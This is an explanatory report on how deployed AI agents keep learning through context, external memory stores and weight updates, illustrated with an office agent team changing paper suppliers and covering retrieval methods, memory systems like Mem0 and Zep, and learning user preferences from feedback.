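# How deployed AI agents and teams of agents learn from memory and human feedback

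## What does it mean for a deployed agent to keep learning?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. It can search a company's files, fill in an order form or send an email. Some agents now work for the same person or business for months, and over that time people correct them, change their minds and give them new kinds of work. The language model inside an agent usually stops changing before the agent is deployed, so whether any of this has a lasting effect depends on where the agent stores it.

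### Models, agents and teams

A language model is a neural network that produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its output depends on billions of numbers inside it, called weights. The developer sets the weights during training, adjusting them repeatedly until the network predicts text well and, in later rounds, follows instructions. The developer normally freezes them at release. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes this as a strict separation between learning and use, in which the model never learns while people are talking to it. Praising a model during a chat therefore does not change its weights, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out.

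A model can draw only on its weights and its context window, which is the text it can take into account at one time. This text includes the user's request, the standing instructions, the conversation so far and any documents. The window is finite, and performance tends to drop before it is full. According to *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recall becomes less accurate as the number of tokens grows. This is partly because the model relates every token to every other, so *n* tokens make *n*² pairs, and doubling the text quadruples the number of pairs.

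Anthropic defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". A tool is a function outside the model, such as a web search or a purchasing system. The model writes a request to use a tool, and the software around the model, called the harness, runs the tool and puts the result into the context window. The model then writes its next request, and the loop continues until the task is finished or something stops it. The harness also supplies the agent's instructions and its memory, if it has one. One continuous run is called a session, and the harness clears the context window when the session ends.

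In a multi-agent system, several agents divide the work. Some teams last for only one task. For example, a lead agent splits a research question among sub-agents, each with a clean context window. A sub-agent may process tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of one or two thousand. Other teams have standing roles, with each agent doing a different job week after week, and these teams need a way to share what each agent learns.

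### An office with three agents

Suppose an office manager, Ana, has a standing team of this kind. One agent takes requests from the staff, a second buys what they need, and a third keeps the books. In January, Ana tells the team to buy printer paper from a supplier called Harlow. In June, after several late deliveries, she tells the requests agent that she now prefers Brightwell.

She says this once, to one agent, but it affects all three. The requests agent should stop quoting Harlow's delivery times to staff, and the purchasing agent should send its next order to Brightwell. The bookkeeping agent's job is harder because it has to expect invoices from Brightwell but still pay Harlow for the paper that arrived in May, so it cannot replace one name with the other everywhere.

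### What counts as continual learning

The agents have learned, in the sense used here, if Ana's change of supplier still affects what they do in July. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a sequence of posts by Subramani, Arike and colleagues on the forum LessWrong, calls an agent a continual learner if it "undergoes persistent updates during deployment". Deployment is when people use a system for real work, as opposed to when its developer trains and tests it.

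That test is more or less yes-or-no, but the introduction to *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* adds a graded one. An agent is an effective continual learner to the extent that it updates constantly, gains useful knowledge and capabilities efficiently from those updates, and keeps the capabilities it already had. A purchasing agent that needed four reminders about Brightwell would pass the yes-or-no test but do badly on efficiency. If learning Brightwell's order form made it worse at every other form, it would fail on keeping existing capabilities.

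An update can pass the yes-or-no test even if it is wrong. Suppose the requests agent records that Ana wants Brightwell for all office supplies, when she meant only paper. That update also persists, and the agent will act on it as readily as on a correct one, so it counts as learning in this sense.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, presents a similar idea, based on what an agent carries from one session to the next. Under its three conditions, an agent must keep its identity across sessions and restarts, have lasting records of its own that it can change, and be able to use those records in later actions. The last condition excludes an agent that saves notes but never reads them. Running time is not a condition, so an agent that wakes once a day and reads its notes qualifies, even though one that runs continuously but erases everything between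 requests does not.

Some writers use the term more narrowly. The article in Transformer argues that current language models cannot learn continually because they lack a counterpart to the hippocampus, the part of the brain that takes in new experiences quickly without overwriting old ones. This conflicts with the broader definition less than it seems to, because the article is about the model by itself, while Subramani and colleagues describe the whole agent, including its harness and stored notes. The agent can therefore learn from Ana even if its model cannot.

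### Three places where a change can stay

Subramani and colleagues list five parts of an agent that can receive lasting updates: the weights, the context window, banks of stored memories, the harness (which they call the scaffold) and the tools. Changes to the harness or the tools persist as files outside the model, much as stored memories do, so three categories are enough for most purposes: the current context, external memory and the weights. *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, a position paper by Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), makes nearly the same division, into a working memory, a long-term memory and a core model.

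**The current context.** When Ana writes "Brightwell from now on", the agent orders from Brightwell for the rest of the session because her message is still in its context window. Researchers call this in-context learning. It takes effect at once and needs no training, but the instruction is lost when the harness clears the window at the end of the session.

A long task can also overrun the window before the session ends. One remedy is compaction, in which the model summarises the conversation and the harness starts a new window from the summary. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, continues from such a summary plus the five files it opened most recently. Anthropic warns that too aggressive a summary can drop a detail whose importance becomes clear only later. For example, a summary could drop Ana's remark about paper, which she made in passing during a long exchange about a conference.

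**External memory.** The agent or its harness records the change outside the model, for example as the note "Since 3 June, Ana buys printer paper from Brightwell," and can load that note into the context window of a later session. *Agent memory* (Rijo, 2026) describes such memory as storage for facts, preferences and past actions that persists each time the context window resets. The storage can be as simple as a text file. Claude Code loads one named CLAUDE.md when it starts work, and the introduction to *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* counts such files as an early form of continual learning.

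In one demonstration, Claude played the video game Pokémon and kept notes as it went. The notes included tallies over thousands of game steps, maps of explored areas, and records of which attacks worked against which opponents. After each context reset, the agent read its notes and resumed playing, in some cases partway through hours of training its characters. Anthropic reports that nobody had prompted it on how to structure this memory. The example comes from Claude's own developer and lacks a controlled comparison, but it shows that an agent can use notes to continue a strategy after repeated context resets.

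**The weights.** Further training can change the model's weights, the numbers it computes with, so that the agent behaves differently without needing a note. For Ana's office, this might mean training the purchasing agent's model on a year of past orders. The result is much harder to inspect than a sentence in a file. Ding and colleagues observe that nobody can delete a fact from weights the way they would delete a row from a database.

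Training a network on new material can also damage skills it already has. Researchers have studied this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since at least 1989. The more easily a network's weights change, the faster it adapts and the more it loses of its old skills. Researchers call this the trade-off between stability and plasticity, and it is a main reason developers do not simply let a model train on each day's conversations.

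Misuse is another reason not to update a model on every piece of user feedback. Transformer notes that if models learned this way, hostile users could easily teach them to be racist. Feedback can still affect the weights later. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that the company may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the user leaves a particular setting on. Any resulting changes appear in a later model and are separate from the memory that serves the individual user.

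### Why a frozen model can act differently next month

Write *w* for the weights, *q* for today's request and *m* for the notes that the harness retrieves from external memory. The agent's next action depends on all of them:

action = *f*(*w*, *q*, *m*)

Freezing the model fixes *w*, but *m* can still change. In May a member of staff asks for ten boxes of paper, the harness retrieves the note about Harlow, and the agent orders from Harlow. In July a member of staff makes the same request in the same words. The weights haven't changed, but the harness now retrieves the note about Brightwell, so the agent orders from Brightwell.

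The agent could act differently in July than in May for reasons other than memory. A tool may return new prices, the vendor may have edited the harness or swapped in a newer model, and model output usually involves some randomness, so even two identical runs can diverge. Only a change that comes through memory is something this agent learned from this office. When Ana sees an order she did not expect, she can't tell from the order alone which of these caused it.

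Continued learning also complicates testing. When a government institute checks a model for dangerous capabilities, it tests a fixed version, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that the findings hold only until the next update. But an agent with an external memory can take in new notes every day while its model stays exactly as the institute tested it. Subramani and colleagues expect that evaluators may be unable to simulate an agent with months of accumulated memories before release.

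Researchers disagree about how far notes alone can take an agent. The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that context and memory can substitute for weight updates for most practical purposes, though its author had not reviewed the literature thoroughly. Subramani and colleagues see a strong case that some learning requires updating the weights, because language models struggle with many interrelated ideas in a context window. Dorovatas and colleagues favor combining memory for quick adaptation with infrequent training to absorb what has accumulated. They argue that a core model that never changes cannot follow fundamental shifts in its data or in what users need.

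The answer probably depends on what the agent has to learn. A change of supplier fits in one sentence, so a note is enough. An experienced buyer might also develop, over years, a feel for which suppliers are about to become unreliable. That is much harder to write down, so the argument for training looks stronger there.

### Products that already keep a memory

Memory between sessions is now an ordinary feature of the large consumer and office assistants. In April 2024, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a list of saved memories, which mostly depended on the user saying "remember this". A year later it added a background process that draws on past chats. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 announcement of a more capable version, gives the scale as hundreds of millions of users and time spans of several years. According to OpenAI's help pages, ChatGPT can also draw on a user's files and on connected apps such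 as Gmail, depending on plan and region.

Claude's memory is on by default for individual users on free and paid plans, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. On 25 August 2026, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Claude's memory now works across both chats and Cowork sessions* that the chat assistant had begun sharing that memory with Cowork, an agent that carries out office tasks. What a user mentions in conversation can therefore affect what the agent later does. However, Cowork sessions that run on the user's own computer do not use the memory, and each project has its own memory, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

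Google's Gemini stores facts that users ask it to keep and can refer to earlier chats, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* states that the memory setting is on by default there. Microsoft says that Microsoft 365 Copilot automatically saves key information from conversations. Copilot keeps these memories in a hidden folder of the user's mailbox, which makes it a clear case of learning outside the model's weights.

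For a business, whether memory is on by default depends on the vendor. In the version Microsoft documents as a preview, Copilot's memory is on unless an administrator or the user turns it off. On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, memory is off until an account owner turns it on, so an office like Ana's could tell its assistant about Brightwell in June and find that the assistant doesn't remember it the next day.

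## How does an agent write, store and retrieve its memories?

On 3 June, Ana messages the requests agent: "Harlow was late again. Let's buy our printer paper from Brightwell from now on." Four steps determine whether that message affects an order in July.

The agent or its harness first writes a memory. It picks out what seems worth keeping and puts it into words, for example "Since 3 June, Ana buys printer paper from Brightwell." The harness then stores the note in external memory, usually with a date and some means of finding it again. On 8 July, a member of staff asks for ten boxes of paper, and the harness retrieves the note by searching the store and copying the best matches into the context window. Finally, the model uses the note and sends the order to Brightwell. (Assume for simplicity that all three of the office's agents read the same store.)

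A mistake at any of these steps can send the order to Harlow. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated town of 25 agents, each with a written memory. The agents' most common errors included failing to retrieve a relevant memory and embellishing memories with invented details. Better search would have helped only with the retrieval failures.

### Seven forms of storage

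An agent can keep the whole conversation. The other common forms of memory are shorter or better organised, but each involves a trade-off. One is a vector index, which holds a list of numbers for each note so that software can search by meaning. Another is a knowledge graph, a network of facts in which each fact joins two things by a relationship. Zep, a company that sells memory software for agents, gives the example "Kendra loves Adidas shoes" in its *Context Graph overview*.

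| Form | Ana's change in this form | What writing can lose | What reading can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw transcript | Her message, word for word | Only what she never typed, such as a phone call | One line among months of conversation |
| Memory note | "Since 3 June, Ana buys printer paper from Brightwell" | Her reason for switching | A note whose wording differs from the request |
| Text file | A line in a file named suppliers.txt | The old line, if the agent overwrites it | The whole file, if its name gives no hint of the contents |
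| Vector index | A list of numbers, stored with the note | Exact details, such as an order number, which the numbers blur | Any note that ranks below the cut-off |
| Knowledge graph | Ana → buys printer paper from → Brightwell | Anything that does not fit the pattern of two things and a relationship | Facts filed under a second entry for the same company |
| Linked wiki pages | A page on Brightwell with links to "Paper" and "Harlow" | Details that the page's summary leaves out | A page that no other page links to |
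| Text loaded at the start of every session | "Paper: Brightwell" | Nearly everything, because space is short | Little, unless the text grows so long that the model overlooks a line |

Most systems combine several of these. For instance, a vector index usually helps find notes or pieces of transcript, but the harness still has to store the text.

Anthropic tested whether combining search with a wiki helped its model Claude Opus 5 answer 25 questions about company documents. The answers met 53% of the grading criteria with search alone and 61% with search plus the wiki, according to a summary on a Korean programming forum, *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026). With so few questions, the gap could easily change if the test were repeated. The wiki gave no clear benefit on another task, where finding a single document was usually enough, and building and maintaining it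 took extra computing.

### How a search by meaning works

A search for the word "paper" will not find a note about "A4 sheets". Many memory systems use embeddings to find such notes. An embedding is a list of numbers, also called a vector, that a neural network computes from a piece of text. The network is trained so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Zep's vectors have 1,024 numbers each.

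To compare a request with a note, the software measures the angle between their two vectors. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

similarity(*q*, *m*) = (*q* · *m*) / (|*q*| |*m*|)

Here *q* is the vector of the request and *m* is the vector of the note. The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. For vectors of only two numbers, say (3, 4) for the request and (4, 3) for the note, the top is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24. Both vectors have length 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0.

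In top-*k* retrieval, the software scores and ranks every note, then copies the best *k* into the context window. The value of *k* varies a good deal. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) mostly used 10 in *A-MEM*, while the memory company Mem0 has cut its default from 100 to 20, according to its migration guide, *Open Source*.

Suppose that *k* is 2 and the request is "Order ten boxes of printer paper." Suppose too that the agent worded its June note less carefully than in the example above, and left out what Ana was buying. The scores here are invented:

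| Note | Similarity | Retrieved? |
|---|---|---|
| "Ana buys printer paper from Harlow." (January) | 0.82 | Yes |
| "The office uses about ten boxes of printer paper a month." (March) | 0.79 | Yes |
| "Ana has switched to Brightwell because of late deliveries." (June) | 0.74 | No |

The agent orders from Harlow, even though the correct information is in its memory. The June note was written without mentioning paper, so it ranks third and is not retrieved. Setting *k* to 3 would retrieve it, but every search would then return more text, most of it irrelevant. The model would also have to notice that the June note overrides the January one. Cosine similarity can't help with that because it measures whether a note is on the same subject as the request, not whether the note is still true.

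*8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes a test of learning from experience, called Continual-ARC, in which one agent framework stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but often failed to retrieve it. The framework selected six memory entries before the agent saw each task, and the right rule was among them on only 40 of the 154 occasions when a puzzle came back and its rule was available.

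Many systems therefore add other kinds of search. Keyword search is better at finding an exact order number, but it can miss a memory that uses a different form of a verb. Mem0's keyword search used to miss a memory containing "attending a meeting" when the question was "what meetings did I attend?" Mem0 now reduces verbs to a common form and combines scores for meaning, keywords and the names of people or things.

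### Two designs from 2023

Park and colleagues' simulated townspeople needed more than similarity, because each of them recorded a constant stream of small events. Their system gave every memory a score with three parts:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Relevance is the cosine similarity between the memory and the current situation. For importance, a language model rates each new memory from 1 to 10 when the system stores it. Cleaning a room got a 2, and asking someone out on a date got an 8. Recency is 0.995^*h*, where *h* is the number of game hours since the system last retrieved the memory, which is about 0.89 after a day and 0.43 after a week. The system rescales each part to run from 0 to 1, adds them with equal weight, and puts as many of the top memories into the context window as will fit.

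The formula would not suit Ana's office very well. The system resets a memory's recency whenever it retrieves that memory, so the note about Harlow would stay "recent" for as long as agents kept ordering from Harlow. A model that rates cleaning a room 2 would probably not rate a change of paper supplier much higher.

The other influential design of that year was MemGPT, by Packer and colleagues, which borrowed paging from operating systems. A computer has a small, fast memory and a large, slow disk. The operating system keeps the data a program is using in the fast memory, moves the rest to disk and fetches it back when the program needs it. MemGPT treats the context window as the fast memory and external storage as the disk. The model itself moves information between them by calling functions, so it can save Ana's message before the message drops out of the window and search for it later.

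### What happens to the note about Harlow

When Ana changes supplier, the system has to write a new note and deal with the January one. Current systems differ most in how they handle the old note.

The design that Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, published has two stages. In the first, a language model reads the latest exchange, the ten messages before it and a running summary of the conversation, and lists facts that may be worth keeping. In the second, the system finds the ten stored memories most similar to each new fact and asks the model to choose one of four operations:

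- add the fact as a new memory
- update an existing memory with the extra detail
- delete a memory that the fact contradicts
- do nothing

Here the model would probably delete the note about Harlow. That would be fine for the purchasing agent, but when Harlow's May invoice arrived, the bookkeeping agent would have no memory of why the office owed the money.

Mem0 has since stopped updating and deleting memories. Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) describes the current method, which makes one call to the model and only adds facts. The company found that overwriting sometimes erased key information and that deletion sometimes removed facts that mattered later. Dropping the update-and-delete stage also roughly halved the time needed to extract facts. An outside review of the open-source code, also titled *Mem0*, confirmed in May 2026 that the software only adds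 facts. The new version also records what the agent reports doing, which the old one often ignored. If the requests agent tells Ana "I've cancelled the standing order with Harlow," the new version can store that as a memory too.

Both notes now survive, and the search has to bring up the right one. Mem0's own results on this are mixed. Its score on LongMemEval, a test of memory across many conversations, rose from 67.8 to 94.4, but the company changed its search at the same time, so keeping old facts may account for only part of the gain. On BEAM, a test with much longer histories, the new version scored 35.7 for resolving contradictions in a history of one million tokens, its lowest score in any category at that length. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a study of the general approach that found worse results. Once facts had changed, an agent with a simple add-only memory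 scored 0.21, lower than the 0.31 scored by an agent with no memory.

Adding a date to each note helps less than one might expect. As *Time and Space* (2026) points out, a timestamp belongs to the memory and does not give the period during which the fact held. Zep's knowledge graph stores both. Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025), in *Zep*, give every fact four dates: when it became true, when it stopped being true, when the system recorded it, and when the system marked it as ended. If Zep processed Ana's message the morning after she sent it, the graph would hold this:

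| Fact | True from | True until | Recorded | Marked as ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana buys printer paper from Harlow | 12 January | 3 June | 12 January | 4 June |
| Ana buys printer paper from Brightwell | 3 June | | 4 June | |

A language model checks each new fact for contradictions with related older ones. When it finds one, Zep keeps the older fact and sets its end date to the new fact's start date, so the bookkeeping agent can still find out who supplied the paper in May. If an order went to Harlow on the evening of 3 June, the separate recording dates show that the change was not yet in the graph. Zep also keeps the original messages and links each fact to its source, so Ana's complaint about late deliveries remains available.

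The three search methods that Rasmussen and colleagues describe for Zep match meaning, keywords and connections in the graph, and none of them searches by date. But Zep copies each fact's start and end dates into the context window, so the model can see that the arrangement with Harlow ended in June if the search returned that fact. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026), which proposes a rival system, is therefore only partly fair in saying that Zep ignores time when it retrieves memories.

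A graph also depends on the step that turns sentences into facts. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) reports that many errors in HippoRAG, another graph memory, now come from identifying the people and things in a text, and fewer from searching the graph. In the office, a system might create separate entries for "Brightwell" and "Brightwell Office Supplies", and a search starting from one could miss facts attached to the other. Zep uses a language model to merge such duplicates, which works as long as the model recognises them.

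A-Mem, built by Xu and colleagues, lets a new note change related notes. It is based on the Zettelkasten, a method of keeping ideas on small cards that refer to one another. Each note contains the original text and its date, along with keywords, tags and a short description that a language model writes. When a new note arrives, the system finds its nearest neighbours by cosine similarity. The language model then selects which of them to link to the new note, and may revise their descriptions, keywords or tags. For example, adding the Brightwell note might change the description of the Harlow note to "Ana's former paper supplier".

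This makes the old note more accurate if the model has understood Ana correctly. If it wrongly concludes that Ana has dropped Harlow for everything, it can add that mistake to a note that was correct. The released software does almost all of its work when it writes a memory, calling the language model twice for each new memory and not at all during the search, according to *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026).

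Xu and colleagues tested A-Mem on questions about long conversations, using the small model GPT-4o-mini. The model used about 2,500 tokens per question with A-Mem and about 16,900 with the full conversation. On questions that required combining information from several sessions, it scored 46 out of 100 with A-Mem and 18 with the full conversation. But on questions that could not be answered from the conversation, which the model should have declined, it scored 50 with A-Mem and 69 with the full conversation.

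### Files that the agent manages itself

In most of the systems above, fixed software decides when to search and which notes to load. MemGPT instead lets the model request its own searches, and file-based memory tools similarly let the agent manage its own folder of notes. Anthropic's *Memory tool* documentation describes six commands that let Claude view, create, rename or delete files, insert a line, or replace text. Claude writes the command, and the developer's application carries it out on the developer's own storage.

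Claude has a standing instruction to view the folder before doing anything else. The application returns a list of file names and sizes, and Claude opens the files that look relevant. It chooses them without a similarity score, so file names matter a lot. Claude would probably open suppliers.txt when someone asks for paper, but it might well skip a note about Brightwell in a file named june-misc.txt.

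Claude can record Ana's change by replacing "Printer paper: Harlow" with "Printer paper: Brightwell". The command fails if the old text does not match exactly or appears more than once, which prevents some accidental edits. This replacement removes Harlow from the file, much as deletion did in Mem0's original design. But Claude can choose its own wording, and a careful agent would write "Brightwell since 3 June; Harlow before that, May invoice still to pay."

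There is little published evidence for the memory tool. Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reports an internal test of complex searches. Combining the memory tool with context editing, which clears old tool results from the context window, improved performance by 39% over the baseline. Context editing alone improved it by 29%, so most of the gain did not depend on the memory tool. Anthropic gave no figure for the memory tool alone.

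### Writing is a prediction

In October, Harlow offers the office a discount on paper, and Ana asks the requests agent whether there is any reason not to go back. The agent needs to know why she left. The note from June contains the supplier, the product and the date, which all seemed important at the time, but not the reason, which would have taken five words to add ("because Harlow kept delivering late").

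Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) points out that an agent has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next. Lorica calls every note a prediction that something will matter later. Keeping more notes does not necessarily make the predictions better. In one experiment Lorica describes, an older model accumulated 413 memory files, while a newer one kept about ten and got much further. The newer model saved plans and rules it had tested, and left out information it could see anyway. It may also have been better at the task, so the experiment doesn't show that keeping fewer notes caused the improvement.

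It can be hard to detect when an agent has left something out of its notes that it will need later. Ding and colleagues warn that a summary can lose an exact date or identifier and still do well on tests of overall recall. An agent can revise its notes between sessions, once it has seen more of what people ask, but it can restore a reason it left out only if some record of that reason survives.

Another approach is for the agent to keep its complete logs and search them when a question arrives, so it decides what is relevant only once it knows the question. Kumar (2026), in *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, reports that this method achieves the best results on all the major memory benchmarks and improves as models get stronger. Kumar was writing for Hatchery, a company with a commercial interest in agent memory.

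The blogger theahura (2026), in *Agentics*, found the opposite on software tasks. Agents that could search their old transcripts did no better, as long as they had other sources of context. The result was unwelcome to theahura, whose company had built a product around the idea that transcripts were valuable.

These two findings are probably compatible. Most questions in memory benchmarks are about things people said in earlier conversations, and a transcript is the obvious place to find the answers. A programming agent can usually learn what it needs from the code and its documentation. Ana's office is more like the benchmarks, because her reason for leaving Harlow appears only in the message she sent on 3 June.

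## How does an agent learn a user's preferences from feedback?

Ana's message of 3 June was easy to learn from because she named both suppliers and gave her reason. Much of what she wants is harder to infer. For example, she might cut two paragraphs from an email the requests agent drafted, or approve an order three seconds after it arrives. The agent then has to guess what she would want next time, or ask her.

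### Explicit and implicit feedback

Users give explicit feedback on purpose, by answering a question, correcting a mistake or rating a result. An agent can also infer preferences from implicit feedback, which is what the user does anyway, such as editing a draft, accepting it or abandoning the task. There is usually far more implicit feedback because it takes no extra effort from the user, but both kinds can mislead the agent about what the user prefers.

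| Feedback | What the agent might conclude | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Ana answers "Recycled" when asked which paper she wants | She prefers recycled paper | She had no view until the agent asked |
| She writes "No, send it to Brightwell" | All paper should come from Brightwell | She meant this order only |
| She gives a reply five stars | The reply was correct | It was flattering, or she liked only one part |
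| She shortens an email | She likes short emails | This recipient was in a hurry |
| She accepts a draft unchanged | The draft was good | She did not read it |
| She leaves halfway through a task | The agent was doing badly | The phone rang |

Even a user's direct answer can mislead an agent if the user had no preference before being asked. If Ana has never thought about recycled paper, her answer may depend on how the agent words the question, but the agent will still store it as a settled view. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that agents should help people construct preferences as well as elicit them.

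An agent can find it hard to tell how widely a correction applies. *TellOnce* (2026), a study of how programming agents learn from corrections, separates a user's lasting preferences from requirements that belong to a single task. A remark that contradicts the agent's memory is also hard to interpret. Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026) point out in *CAPTURE* that it could be a real change of mind, a wish that applies in one setting, or sarcasm. For example, if Ana says "Great, Harlow again" sarcastically, the agent should not record that she likes Harlow.

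Edits show what the user changed but not why. *DoubleAgents* (2025) describes an assistant that compares its draft of an email with the version the user sent. If the user replaced "Best regards" with "Thanks", the assistant records the change and its context. It ignores edits that affect only content, such as a corrected date. This keeps many one-off facts out of memory, but it would also miss a pattern such as a user always moving deliveries from Monday to Tuesday.

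An unedited draft is especially ambiguous feedback. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, asked people to adapt article summaries for a given audience. They excluded 16 participants who left the first summary untouched, assuming they were not taking the task seriously. An agent that counts every unedited draft as approval would have inferred preferences from all 16.

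### Asking first and accepting corrections

Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, combine two kinds of explicit feedback in a method called PAHF, after the initials of "Personalized Agents from Human Feedback". The agent keeps a separate set of short notes about each user and goes through three steps for every task:

1. It searches its notes for relevant preferences. If they do not settle what the user wants, it asks a question.
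2. It acts on the retrieved preference or the user's answer.
3. If the user corrects it afterwards, it revises its notes.

If Ana had not named a supplier in January, the purchasing agent would have found no note about paper, asked her which supplier to use, and saved her answer, "Harlow". It would then have ordered from Harlow without asking again until she corrected it in June.

Answers and corrections go through the same filter before they reach memory. A language model first runs a salience check, a yes-or-no test of whether the message contains any personal information. If Ana replied with something like "Thanks, that's exactly right", her message would probably fail the check and the system would discard it, even though it would be evidence that the note was still correct on that date.

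If the message passes, the model condenses it into a short note, and the system finds the most similar existing note. If the similarity is above a set threshold, the model merges the two notes and the result replaces the old one. Otherwise, the system adds the new note separately.

"Ana now buys printer paper from Brightwell" would probably be similar enough to the January note for the two to be merged. "Ana has switched to Brightwell" might not be, and the agent would then hold two conflicting notes. A merge could also erase the mention of Harlow too early, as deletion could in Mem0's original design.

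A merge might also lose exceptions. In an example from Liang and colleagues, an agent has learned that Avery, a simulated user, likes herbal tea, but iced tea when thirsty. Avery then switches from herbal tea to coffee, and the agent's next summary of its notes mentions only coffee. The agent may have lost the iced tea exception from memory, or it may have left it out of that summary.

### How many mistakes the agent should make

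Liang and colleagues also prove a limit on the number of mistakes, using five quantities:

- *T* is the number of tasks.
- *K* is the largest number of times the user's preferences change. Between changes they stay fixed.
- *γ* (gamma) is the share of tasks that are ambiguous, meaning that what the agent knows so far leaves a substantial chance of choosing wrongly.
- *k* is the number of questions the agent may ask on an ambiguous task.
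- *m* is the number of possible answers to each question.

They compare the agent with an ideal one that always knows what the user wants and so makes no mistakes. The expected number of extra mistakes is

*O*(*K* + *γT* · *m*^(−*k*))

The *O* means the true number is at most a constant multiple of the expression in brackets. The first term covers the user's changes of mind. After each change, the agent makes a mistake, the user corrects it, and the agent gets clear tasks right until the next change. The second term covers the *γT* ambiguous tasks. A well-chosen question with *m* possible answers divides the chance of a wrong action by at least *m*, so *k* questions reduce it to at most *m*^(−*k*).

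Suppose an agent handles 1,000 tasks, a fifth of them ambiguous, and the user's preferences change five times. Then *γT* = 200, and if the agent never asks questions, it makes on the order of 200 mistakes on the ambiguous tasks. If it asks two questions with four possible answers each, then *m*^(−*k*) = 4^(−2) = 1/16, and the term for ambiguous tasks falls to 200/16 = 12.5. Adding the five preference changes brings the total to 17.5, ignoring constants.

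An agent that learns only from corrections makes a number of mistakes proportional to *γT*. Learning only from questions can be worse, with mistakes proportional to *T*. In the proof, a user switches once between two options at a random moment. Nothing in the requests reveals the switch, so even the best strategy without corrections is wrong on about a quarter of tasks on average.

The agent could avoid this by asking at the right moment, but it asks only when it is unsure. Once it has the note "Ana buys printer paper from Harlow", a request for paper no longer looks ambiguous. If Ana changes her mind, the note becomes stale without becoming any less clear. The agent therefore keeps ordering from Harlow and has no reason to ask. (Stale memories cause trouble well beyond preferences, as a later section explains.)

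The proof generously assumes that users answer truthfully, that every question divides the possibilities evenly, and that a correction always reveals the right action. The bound also leaves out the user's time. With two questions on each of 200 ambiguous tasks, Ana would have to answer 400 questions. Five questions per task would reduce the second term to about 0.2, but she would have to answer 1,000.

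Under Hossain and colleagues' rule, asking is worthwhile when the burden of the question plus the chance of a misleading answer is smaller than the chance of acting wrongly without asking. If a question is a tenth as bad as a mistake and one answer in twenty misleads, the agent should ask only if its chance of a mistake without asking is above 15%. In their system, they tuned the threshold so that the agent would ask at most once in every twelve interactions.

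### Testing agents on users who change their minds

Liang and colleagues tested PAHF with simulated users in two settings. In the household setting, 40 users asked a robot, simulated in text, to fetch things or put them away. Their preferences depended on the circumstances. For example, one user normally wanted black coffee but preferred herbal tea when drowsy. In the shopping setting, 20 users asked for help buying products such as laptops and cameras. The agent had to choose one of three products or buy nothing, and a product was acceptable only if every listed feature suited the user.

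The test had four phases:

1. The agent started with an empty memory and learned from feedback.
2. It handled new requests from the same users without any feedback.
3. The users' preferences changed, the requests from phase 1 came back, and the agent could learn from feedback again.
4. It handled another set of requests without feedback.

Each phase contained 1,200 household tasks, or 30 per user, and 900 shopping tasks, or 45 per user. The researchers compared PAHF with an agent that had no memory, one that could only ask questions beforehand, and one that could learn only from corrections. Agents that could ask were limited to one question per task. These are the percentages of tasks that each agent got right in the two phases without feedback:

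| Agent | Household, before change | Household, after change | Shopping, before change | Shopping, after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Questions only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| PAHF (both) | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

One passage in the paper gives 67.9% and 70.5% as the household results after the change. The paper's table and the project's website list them as the results before the change, and this report does the same.

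The household results fit the theory well. After the change, the agent that could only ask questions did nine points worse than the agent with no memory. It rarely asked anything in phase 3, even though it was systematically wrong. The agents that accepted corrections recovered.

Asking questions improved the final scores less than one might expect. After the change, PAHF beat the corrections-only agent by half a point in the household setting, which is within the margin of error. Questions mainly helped earlier, when PAHF made fewer mistakes while learning. The table does not include those mistakes. Ana might well find it worth answering a question to avoid a wrong order in the first week.

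The shopping results fit the theory less well. The questions-only agent improved from 34.4% to 56.0% after preferences changed, so its old notes did not hold it back in the way the theory describes. All three agents with memory improved a lot between the two shopping tests, and the second round of learning may have helped them more than the outdated notes hurt.

The largest weakness is that the users were simulated. The language model GPT-4o played them in the main experiments, and fixed rules judged the purchases in the shopping setting. The feedback was also much clearer than people usually give. When the robot brought the wrong drink, a simulated user explained that it used to prefer herbal tea and now preferred coffee. A real person might complain without saying what they wanted, then get the coffee themselves. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that PAHF does not explicitly handle inconsistent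 or mistaken feedback.

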